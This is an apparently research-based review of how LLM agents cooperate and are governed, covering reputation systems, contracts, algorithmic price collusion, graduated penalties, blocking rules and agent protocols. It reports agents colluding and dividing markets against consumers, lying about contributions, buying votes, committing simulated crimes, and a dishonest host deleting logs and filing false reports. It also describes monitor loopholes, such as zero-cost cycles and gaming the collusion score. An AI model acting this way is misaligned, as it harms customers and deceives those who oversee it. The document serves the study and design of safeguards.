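Reputation was the weakest device in *CoopEval*, and giving the models more of the history that the theory calls for did not help. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Reputation worked much better in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025).

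In the RepuNet system, an agent writes a short judgement of its partner after each encounter and gives the partner a score from −1 to 1. It may then gossip about the partner and decides whether to stay in contact. In a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game, cooperation collapsed without RepuNet but lasted with it. Well-regarded agents formed clusters and cut off those that exploited others. Unlike people, the agents preferred to pass on good news about one another. Removing any part of the system reduced cooperation. Ng and Shen put the improvement in one game at 19% to 85%.

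According to Zhu and colleagues, RepuNet is weaker evidence about selfish agents because its population included altruistic ones from the start. Their own system had only self-interested agents, running on eight models, and public gossip still increased cooperation and isolated persistent defectors. Reasoning models cooperated when a good reputation would benefit them later and held back when it would not.

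The freedom to leave a partner probably explains much of the difference. *CoopEval* assigned partners at random, so an agent that distrusted its partner could protect itself only by defecting, which damaged its own record. RepuNet's agents could leave such a partner. The market results support this explanation. Public scores alone left honest agents below the baseline (1,105), while scores combined with the freedom to change neighbours put them well above it (1,352). An operator that publishes ratings should therefore let agents choose whom they deal with.

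### Choosing which agent to send

Principals face a strategic game before their agents meet, because each must choose how to design its agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* describes two firms that send agents to bargain over a contract. Each firm can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. Acting in their own interest, both firms choose the cheap model and the second adds the tool, which gives each a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23.

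The platform that hosts the bargaining might act as a mediator at this stage. If it bans the tool, both firms still choose cheap models, but their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The second firm's share falls slightly, to 3.85, so that firm might object.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used records of real bargaining between 13 models. Restricting both sides to one company's models raised total welfare by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded one older model from that family. Otherwise, both sides could settle on the older model and end up worse off than with no restriction. Recommending a pair of models, and giving principals vouchers if both followed the advice, raised welfare by about 30%. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original welfare.

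Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that markets sometimes correct themselves, and that restrictions can discourage innovation or harm the makers of excluded tools. They therefore want research into when mediation is justified, and suggest counting tool makers among the affected parties.

### What contracts cannot cover

Suppose two firms' agents build software together under a contract that penalises anyone who contributes nothing. Each agent can still choose high or low effort, and nobody can verify which. If high effort costs a firm 3 and brings each firm 2, a firm loses 1 by choosing it, so both choose low effort. Each would gain 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 if both chose high effort.

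*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) builds a general argument on this weakness. It draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that cannot provide for every situation. The paper's model groups together all the situations that a contract must treat alike, and calls each group an incontractible cell. Suppose the best total catch from a lake is 40 tonnes after a good breeding season and 10 after a bad one, but no court can establish which kind of season it was. Both seasons then fall in the same cell, and any single limit in the contract will be wrong for at least one of them.

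The cooperation gap is the expected difference between the best possible total payoff and the total in the best equilibrium a mechanism can produce among selfish agents. Under a condition called strict incontractibility, every available mechanism provably leaves a positive gap. The gap is at least the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest loss from any suboptimal choice. If that probability is 0.1 and that loss is 2, the gap is at least 0.2.

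The conclusion follows almost directly from the condition, which assumes that under every available mechanism there are situations where the best outcome is not an equilibrium. Agents must fall short in those situations, and they cannot make up the loss elsewhere because they can never do better than the best outcome. The proof is sound, but it leaves open how often the condition holds. Huang and colleagues agree that the condition fails when a contract can cover everything that matters, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. They first wrote that no "realistic" mechanism could remove the loss, but the abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, uses the narrower word "common" instead.

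Prosocial agents can close the gap. Huang and colleagues define such an agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus *λ* times everyone's total payoff. In the software example, a firm's high effort lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, so any *λ* above 1 makes high effort worthwhile. The agents must know which action is best even though the contract cannot refer to it. In the lake example, they would have to know what kind of season it was.

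Huang and colleagues tested five models in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. The table shows the average percentage of available welfare that the models achieved.

| | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Told to maximise their own payoff** | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| **Given neither instruction** | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| **Told to maximise the group's total** | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

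Under enforced contracts, the selfish agents trailed the prosocial ones by about 60 points. When there was no hidden effort, the difference was 16 points, which could have been due to chance. The selfish agents usually obeyed the part of the contract that others could check, but put in less effort.

The middle row casts some doubt on the claim that agents must be made prosocial. Huang and colleagues estimate from play without contracts that four of the five models have a *λ* at or near zero. Yet with no instruction to be prosocial, the models reached nearly 90% once they had an agreement, even one that nobody enforced. Making an agreement seems to have changed their behaviour in a way that the estimate of *λ* does not capture. The bottom row is less impressive than it looks because the prompt told those agents to pursue the quantity that the table measures.

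In a second experiment, agents sharing a fishery made mistakes that better-drafted contracts could have prevented. Even when the lake refilled at a known rate, they set catch limits far below what it could sustain. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which a contract was clearly wasteful. As a result, when the refill rate was known, enforced contracts reduced total gains, while unenforced agreements raised them.

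### Designing institutions or training dispositions

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers must build agents to be intrinsically prosocial. Tewolde and colleagues prefer mechanisms that work on selfish agents, because prosocial prompts and training help only if developers and users choose to adopt them. They repeat this argument in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

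Competition discourages that choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator would against the same partner, so every principal gains by switching to an agent that defects. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse.

The proposed remedy is to let agents inspect each other's code and deal only with proven cooperators, in which case cooperators would earn 2 and defectors 1. But someone would have to run the inspections and exclude the agents that failed, so prosocial agents would still depend on an institution.

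Cooperative behaviour may also spread without such checks. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one aligned agent could pass this behaviour on to unmodified agents through conversation alone. If this holds widely, developers would not have to train every agent to cooperate. Conversation can also undermine cooperation. In Ng and Shen's market, private messages turned honest traders against each other.

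How well an institution works depends on the agents that use it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents could vote on rules for a shared resource and give up some of their own gains to punish one another. Some models sustained cooperation better than others under the same arrangements. An operator that changes the models it admits should therefore retest its rules.

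The two camps overlap. Zhijing Jin co-wrote both *CoopEval* and *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, and in a workshop poster Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that "aligned individuals are not enough". The experiments support using contracts and mediators to govern behaviour that others can observe, while the agents' dispositions matter most for behaviour that others can't observe.

Both approaches also require deciding whose welfare counts. A mediator that protects honest traders could just as easily help two competing shops keep prices high, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. Prosocial agents would do the same harm if they counted the shops' welfare but not the customers'. A marketplace can refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but it then needs rules about which agreements are acceptable and a way to detect those that agents make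 in private.

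## Writing rules with monitoring and graduated penalties

Two sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without making any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. If each expects the other to answer a price cut with cuts of its own, neither gains by cutting first. A marketplace cannot stop this by refusing to enforce price-fixing contracts, and competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. The marketplace's designer therefore needs rules about sellers' conduct, a way to monitor it and penalties large enough to deter violations.

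### Collusion that nobody programmed

Pricing software can learn to collude by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies simple learning algorithms that set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate and began with no knowledge of the market, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion was weaker with three or four firms but still substantial. The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, leaving some doubt about whether such collusion would happen in practice.

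Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit over 300 rounds, without mentioning collusion. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 1.93. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts, and rose further when the prompt warned against undermining profitability than when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor sells more. The researchers also rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. They later found prices above the competitive level with GPT-5.2 as well. Neither prompt asked for anything improper, so a regulator would struggle to prevent this by banning certain instructions.

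The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stations do not announce that they use pricing algorithms, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted algorithms. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise the research in an article with the same title. They put the average increase at about 15%, and at almost 40% where every station had adopted algorithms. The 40% figure is well above the 28% that Hammond and colleagues cite for duopolies. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

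Firms can also collude by dividing up products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two agents each decided how much of two products to make. This is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and total output determines the price. The price of each product was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total output of that product. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the product that was cheaper to make was different for each firm.

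If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, so that each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800 a round, 356 more than when they compete.

In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely, and consumer surplus (what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay) fell to about 73% of its competitive level. Many of the six models Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, but only a few also restricted output in ways that harmed consumers.

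### How large a penalty must be

Let *G* be what an agent gains by breaking a rule and *S* the penalty. Let *p* be the chance that the monitor penalises a violator, and *q* the chance that it penalises an agent that has complied. A violator expects *G* − *pS*, and a compliant agent expects −*qS*. Complying is at least as good if

(*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ *G*

Suppose *G* is 100, *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.05. The penalty must be at least 100 / 0.25 = 400. If the monitor never made false accusations, 333 would be enough. Pierucci and colleagues use the condition for that case, *pS* ≥ *G*, which leaves out *q*. If the penalty were 333 and the monitor did make false accusations, a violator would gain 100 and expect only 83 in extra penalties.

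With a penalty of 400, a compliant agent also loses an average of 20 a round to mistaken penalties, and it may leave a market that is worth less than that. If better monitoring raised *p* to 0.6, the penalty could fall to 182 and the compliant agent's average loss to 9. If *p* and *q* were equal, no penalty would deter violations, because agents would be penalized equally often whether or not they obeyed.

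The required penalty grows if the violation goes on for several rounds before the monitor can judge it. Over five rounds the gain is 500, so the penalty must be 2,000. A fixed fine of 400 would add only 100 to a violator's expected losses. The designer can instead charge 400 for each round of the violation, so that the fine grows with the gain.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes a model by the economist Joseph Harrington that supports this approach. In the model, fixed fines alone do not affect the price a cartel settles on, but damages that accumulate with the overcharge lower it.

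### From a written rule to a governance graph

Software can enforce a rule only if the rule specifies who must do what, when, and what follows if they don't. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a grammar for such rules in 1995. Pierucci and colleagues used a version of it to write this rule for a two-product market:

| Part | Question it answers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
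| **Attribute** | Who? | any firm in the market |
| **Deontic** | Must, may or must not? | must |
| **Aim** | Do what? | choose independently |
| **Object** | Choose what? | the quantity of each product |
| **Condition** | When does the rule apply? | when public market data contain evidence of collusion |
| **Or else** | What follows? | the firm moves from "active" to "warning" |

A program cannot observe whether a firm chose independently, so it has to rely on evidence, such as whether each firm has specialised in one product. The threshold for that evidence therefore determines what the rule forbids in practice.

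The "or else" part links the rule to the standings in the governance graph.

| Standing | Consequence | Way back to active |
|---|---|---|
| **Active** | none | |
| **Warning** | a public notice, with no charge | the warning expires |
| **Fined** | loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | clean conduct, or a credit earned over two clean rounds that lowers the fine by one level |
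| **Suspended** | no production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | the suspension expires |

One program, the Oracle, compares quantities and market shares with fixed thresholds. Another, the Controller, changes a firm's standing, but only along the paths in the graph. Neither program uses a language model to decide. Firms can see the possible penalties in advance.

The lowest fine is fairly weak. It takes 630 from a profit of 1,800. Even if the monitor makes no false accusations, it must impose this fine in at least 56% of the rounds in which the firms divide the market to outweigh their gain of 356. With the highest fine, 20% of those rounds is enough.

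Suppose the monitor catches the firms every time, and each further violation moves them one step along the graph:

| Round | Standing | Profit from dividing the market | Profit from competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | active | 1,800 | 1,444 |
| **2** | warning | 1,800 | 1,444 |
| **3** | fined 35% | 1,170 | 1,444 |
| **4** | fined 75% | 450 | 1,444 |
| **5** | fined 100% | 0 | 1,444 |
| **Total** | | 5,220 | 7,222 |

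Firms that persist lose about 2,000 each over the five rounds. But firms that stop after round 2 keep an extra 711 each and could try again once the warning expires. Pierucci and colleagues list such "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that future tests should look for. One solution would be to make later fines cover the profits from the warning period too.

Warnings are still useful because they protect innocent agents from a monitor's mistakes. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 30% of violators and 5% of compliant agents each round. If it fines agents only after flags in two successive rounds, and its errors are independent, an agent that violates the rule in both rounds has a 9% chance of a fine and one that complies has a 0.25% chance. The fine must rise to 2,286 to outweigh a gain of 200, but the compliant agent now expects to lose only about 6 over the two rounds, compared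 with 40 under immediate fines. This protection disappears if the errors repeat, as they might for an honest firm that specialises because its costs are unusual.

### The Cournot experiment

In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues tested the governance graph in Lin and colleagues' two-product market. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts banned collusion, market division and output restriction. In the third, the governance graph was in force, and every round each firm received a notice of its standing and how to improve it.

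The researchers sorted each run into one of five tiers, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how two measures compared with their values under competition. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which for two firms runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm spreads its output between the products.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
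|---|---|---|---|
| **Average tier** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| **Strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini, the average tier was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The graph reduced the average tier in all six configurations. If the graph had no effect, there would be about a 3% chance that all six averages would move in the same direction.

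The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one enforcement action. The threat of fines alone was therefore not enough to make most firms comply. The Controller suspended firms only 12 times and refused another 244 suspension requests because the evidence had not persisted long enough.

### Whether the score measured collusion

The Oracle's signals include concentration and specialisation, which also determine the tier. A firm that spreads its output to avoid a fine therefore improves its score automatically, whatever happens to prices. The market's own formulas give three possible outcomes:

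| | Each firm's output (cheap product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 47, 27 | 63.33 | 1,444 | 0 |
| **Divided market, high output** | 80, 5 | 57.50 | 1,438 | 4 |
| **Even split, low output** | 30, 30 | 70.00 | 1,500 | 0 |

The middle outcome counts as severe collusion, although customers pay less than under competition. In the last outcome, customers pay the full monopoly price, but the score shows no collusion. The Oracle might catch this case because it also checks whether firms' quantities stay suspiciously alike. However, the advice in the notices to "diversify across commodities" pushes firms towards this outcome.

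The middle outcome may have been common. Pierucci and colleagues note that the agents in Lin and colleagues' original experiments often settled near 80 and 5. In Pierucci and colleagues' own ungoverned runs, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829, about what competing firms would earn in 28 rounds. The runs probably lasted longer than that, since the agents' prompts had room for 30 rounds of history and the original experiment lasted 50, so the ungoverned firms probably earned less than competing firms would have. Total profit fell to $66,815 under the graph, but fines may account for much of that drop. The experiment is good evidence that enforcement changes how firms divide production, but much weaker evidence that it protects customers.

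The wording of the notices may also have had an effect. Every round, they reminded each firm of its standing, its past fines and its progress towards relief, while the written ban never changed. A condition with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the wording from that of the fines.

Garra's experiment shows that penalties can work without any wording, because its agents never learned that penalties existed. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices in Fish and colleagues' market. Garra's regulator reduced each firm's profit by its accumulated overcharge multiplied by a chance of detection, and the agents saw only the lower profit. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, agents given the prompt that encouraged high prices scored 0.57 with no regulator, 0.24 with a warning that someone was monitoring the market, and 0.08 with the hidden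 penalty. The regulator penalised high prices, which the index also measures, but price is much closer to the harm than specialisation is. Garra ran each combination of prompt and condition only seven times, with a single model.

Pierucci and colleagues also chose their fine schedule by screening candidates on how well they reduced severe market division in this market. They then kept that schedule unchanged for a new set of runs, so luck in the screening doesn't explain the result. However, a market with different costs or more firms might need another schedule.

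Suspension is also a poor remedy when there are only two firms, because if one has to stop production, the other becomes a monopolist. With its limit of 100 units, the remaining firm would earn the most by charging 72.50 for its cheap product and 77.50 for the other, both higher than the price under collusion.

Replacing an agent can have a similar effect. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), three of five pairs of pricing agents running on GPT-6-Luna colluded. Researchers then restarted each colluding market from the same point with both original agents, with one replaced or with both replaced. Across the three markets, prices stayed collusive in all 30 rounds with the original agents, in nine of 30 with one replaced and in one of 30 with both replaced. But the new agents started near the highest price allowed, so replacing an agent ended collusion by pushing prices even higher.

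### High prices without a cartel

Firms may charge a high price because they are colluding, but also because they misread demand or because their agents add the same markup whatever the competitor does. In a cartel, each member keeps its price high because the others would punish a cut. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests for such punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's response with what the rival does in the original. If both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also moves to 1.63 has matched the cut in full.

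One group of small language models trained against a competitor that copied the model's last price, and a second group trained against one that tried to undercut it. When the trained agents played against copies of themselves, both groups could earn almost the same profit as a cartel. Agents from the first group ignored a competitor's 10% price cut. In four of nine training runs, agents from the second group matched the cut and made it unprofitable. This difference would not be visible from prices and profits alone.

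Tran and Yu found punishment in only one of nine language models that set prices without special training, GPT-5.2. Many agents wrote about price wars but never started one. This fits Fish and colleagues' finding that fear of a price war keeps prices high, since an agent can fear retaliation even when its rivals would not retaliate.

A designer who wants lower prices might fine both kinds of agent. But if the rule forbids collusion, fining an agent for a fixed markup is a false accusation, which raises *q* and therefore the penalty needed for everyone. An agent that estimates demand poorly might need better information, while a cartel needs a penalty that outweighs its gains. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that retaliate against price cuts.

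### Who does the punishing

Communities used graduated penalties long before software existed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. Those whose systems lasted usually had clear limits on who could use the resource, rules suited to local conditions, and a way for most users to help change those rules. Users did the monitoring or held the monitors to account. Penalties began small and grew with the seriousness and number of offences. The communities also had cheap ways to settle disputes, and outside governments let them organise. Large systems were organised at several levels.

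A small first penalty makes sense in such a community because the offender may have made a mistake or faced an emergency. It also reassures everyone else that the monitors are paying attention.

The governance graph borrows the rising penalties but little else. The firms had no say in the rules and could not appeal. More fundamentally, monitoring by participants is much better suited to protecting shared resources than to preventing price-fixing. A fisher loses when a neighbour takes too much, and so has a reason to report it, but members of a cartel gain from each other's violations, and the customers who lose are outside the group.

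Even where participants would benefit from enforcement, each may prefer to leave it to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of seven agents running on the same model. In each of 15 rounds, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. When all seven agents were in one group, each token an agent contributed returned only 0.23 tokens to that agent but 1.6 to the group.

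In each round, agents also chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could spend one token to take three tokens from another member or give that member one. In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| | Free-riding | Choice of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0% | 98% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0% | 100% |
| **o1-mini** | 69% | 28% |
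| **o1-preview** | 51% | 48% |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 7% | 43% |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 0% | 100% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 30% | 70% |

The four models without special training in reasoning never free-rode, while the two o1 models often did. The o3-mini results don't fit a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation, and o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning were each run only once. All of these models are now old. The results were more consistent on sanctions: every model gave out more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the original human experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Voluntary punishment may also go wrong when agents use it, as it did in Ng and Shen's market.

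The alternative is to put one agent in charge of monitoring and enforcement. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added a manager that could see every contribution and hand out rewards and punishments. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager or communication, and in 100% with a manager. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, but it kept breaking its promises. The researchers credit the manager, but the groups with managers could also communicate. In a separate test, communication alone raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so the manager may have added little.

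The manager's post also created new problems. When it came with a salary, five of the six models offered private deals to win votes, compared with two when it was unpaid. In groups where every agent ran on the same model, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. Anonymous punishment made most models more likely to lie about their contributions. A fixed program like the Oracle needs no election or salary, but someone still has to choose its thresholds and correct its mistakes, and the firms it fines have a strong incentive to influence that person.

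## Blocking forbidden actions and keeping a record all parties can check

A fine deters an agent only if someone detects and proves the violation and the agent cares about the loss. Blocking the action, as Ghoroghi proposes for heating commands in a building, doesn't depend on any of these conditions.

Blocking is most valuable when a penalty would come too late or would have to be larger than the principal could pay. Hu and Rong (2025) point out in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that a single action may do catastrophic harm before any penalty is imposed, and that a penalty won't deter an attacker who is willing to lose the money. If the monitor catches only 1% of thefts, the penalty must be at least 100 times the gain to deter theft, and few principals could pay that after a large theft.

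### What a blocking rule requires

A program can block a forbidden action only if it can recognise the action from its form, such as which tool the agent called, for what amount, and how often it has done so before. In the two-product market of the previous section, a program could refuse any output above 60 units, but it could not refuse an output because the firms had secretly agreed on it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites theoretical work on why no filter that judges messages by their meaning can be complete. One reason is that an attacker can build a forbidden message out of permitted pieces.

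The rule also has to cover close substitutes for the forbidden action. One of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulations allowed a limited number of each crime, and agents used up their allowance of intimidation and then moved on to punching.

Somebody other than the offender must also be able to refuse the action. A company can put a guard program around its own agent, but the company can also switch that program off. Other parties are safe only if the check happens at the point where the action would affect them. A single host could check everything for everyone, but then all the parties would depend on the host's honesty. The alternative is to let every affected party check each action and refuse it.

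### Identity, records and deposits

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes shared systems outside the agents that could support such checks. It compares these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in ways that driver training alone cannot. Suppose a café's agent pays a stranger's agent for coffee that never arrives.

The café first needs to know which agent it dealt with. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, since copies of the same model can serve different users. It can also link helper agents to the agent that created them. Identity binding connects the agent to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep that name private and release it if the café brought a legal claim. Binding also makes false-name bidding harder. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity also cover the software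 version, the tasks the agent may perform and evidence of its past behaviour.

A certificate is a signed statement about an agent, for instance that a person reviews its purchases. The statement is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

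A signed log would let the café prove what the agents had agreed. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a given digital signature, but anyone can check it, so the seller's agent could not later deny its promise. If each entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, anyone checking the log can detect changes to old entries. Hu and Rong warn that an agent may still log only the actions that make it look good.

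The café could have avoided the loss by paying into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the coffee arrives. The marketplace could also require sellers to post a deposit, which they lose if they break the rules. A deposit large enough to cover serious harm would exclude small firms, but if the deposit is small, an agent could behave well on small orders and then cheat on a large one.

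Finally, the marketplace could reverse the payment, though nobody can reverse a physical injury. Chan and colleagues also note that people have less reason to supervise their agents if they can easily undo mistakes. One remedy is insurance that makes the user bear part of each loss.

### How agent protocols establish trust

Agents from different owners need a protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, covers purchases. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. In 2025, Hu and Rong compared A2A, AP2 and ERC-8004 by the kinds of evidence an agent could base its trust on.

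| Reason to trust | A2A | AP2 | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent's own claims** | an "agent card" listing its skills | approved list of participants | a public profile |
| **Credentials from others** | ordinary web certificates and logins | signed permission for a purchase | optional |
| **Proof of what happened** | none | the same signed permission | independent checks of an agent's work |
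| **Money at risk** | none | left to insurers and others | deposits behind those checks |
| **Reputation** | none | left to payment firms' risk systems | public ratings |
| **Limits on action** | left to each company's own controls | agents never handle card details directly | only where a program on the blockchain carries out the action |

A2A has since become more established. IBM's rival protocol merged into it in August 2025, and version 1.0 added signed agent cards in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A signature shows who issued the card, but not whether the agent has the abilities listed on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that both MCP and A2A still lack attestation, technical proof of what software is running. *A2ABreak* (2026) points out that A2A also hides each agent's internal state by design, so a client cannot verify what another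 agent does with its data.

The data company Eon ran into these gaps in practice. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, it reports that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. Eon would still choose A2A.

AP2 gives stronger evidence that somebody authorised a payment. But *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that the signature may come from a key held by the company that provides the agent. In that case, the user has to trust the company to sign only what the user wanted.

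ERC-8004 is designed to cover the most kinds of evidence, but it has performed poorly in early use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid profile and a working service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
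| **Reviewers that appeared to be coordinated fakes** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents left with no valid ratings once those reviewers' ratings are removed** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| **Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account for almost nothing. The registry for independent checks, which should provide the strongest evidence, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) reports that several agent protocols were still competing for adoption as of December 2026.

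### Crime in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared blocking with punishment in 79 runs of a simulated town across four studies. They have an interest in the result, since two of them designed the CoordX protocol they tested and all three designed its system of rules. To limit the effect of that interest, they registered each study's hypotheses in advance and published every run.

Ten agents lived in the town, all running on the same version of xAI's Grok. They had 39 tools, including ones for working, talking and voting. Four were crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers chose Grok because its agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation called Emergence World.

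Under CoordX, every action is a signed entry in a shared record, and a rule determines whether the entry is valid. The strictest rule blocked all four crime tools. In the 18 runs with this rule, it blocked 341 attempts and no crime took place. Signing every action without enforcing any rule made little difference.

The second and third studies also tested punishment. In some runs, the town relied on witnesses to prove a reported crime, and in others it used the signed record. The table gives totals over five runs for each arrangement. Runs lasted three simulated days in the second study and two in the third, so the two studies' crime totals are not directly comparable.

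| | Crimes | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second study: no enforcement** | 191 | 3 | 0 |
| **Second study: punishment, witnesses** | 267 | 43 | 17 |
| **Second study: punishment, signed record** | 260 | 11 | 11 |
| **Second study: crimes blocked** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Third study: punishment, witnesses** | 154 | 50 | 21 |
| **Third study: punishment, signed record** | 118 | 39 | 36 |

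In the second study, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. In the third study, they could report from anywhere, and the record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses.

This gap mostly reflects the researchers' assumptions. The program accepted a witness's report with a fixed probability taken from Australian police figures, such as 48.6% for intimidation. The record proved every report that matched a real crime, and the three reports it failed to prove didn't match any. Crime was lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs, which is more informative. But this result has two possible explanations, because the agents' instructions said that a reported crime was "always proven" in one case and only that it "may be proven" in the other.

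One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the third study and committed 86% of the crimes. After a sanction, the median time until the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The study shows that sanctions did not override one agent's instructions, but it is much weaker evidence about agents not instructed to cause trouble. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the condition with witnesses and 11 in the condition with the record.

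The penalties were also too weak. An agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Since agents reported about a third of crimes, Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate the expected loss at 69 points with the record and 34 with witnesses, both less than the gain. Intimidation would have been unprofitable only if agents had reported at least 38% of cases with the record or 78% with witnesses. Unlike blocking, penalties also depend on agents' willingness to report, and reporting was risky, as offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

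### When the rule-keeper cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program ran the town, so an ordinary central log and guard program could have produced the same results. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation hosted the town, blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged reports. In the others, each organisation checked every action for itself, and an agent's action went ahead only if both other organisations accepted it.

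Half of the runs included a dishonest organisation, to which Anchor belonged. This organisation let its own agents commit crimes and deleted the evidence from its log. Every four hours, it also filed a false report against an innocent agent from another organisation.

| | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest host** | 0 | none filed |
| **Dishonest host** | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| **Shared record, all honest** | 0 | none filed |
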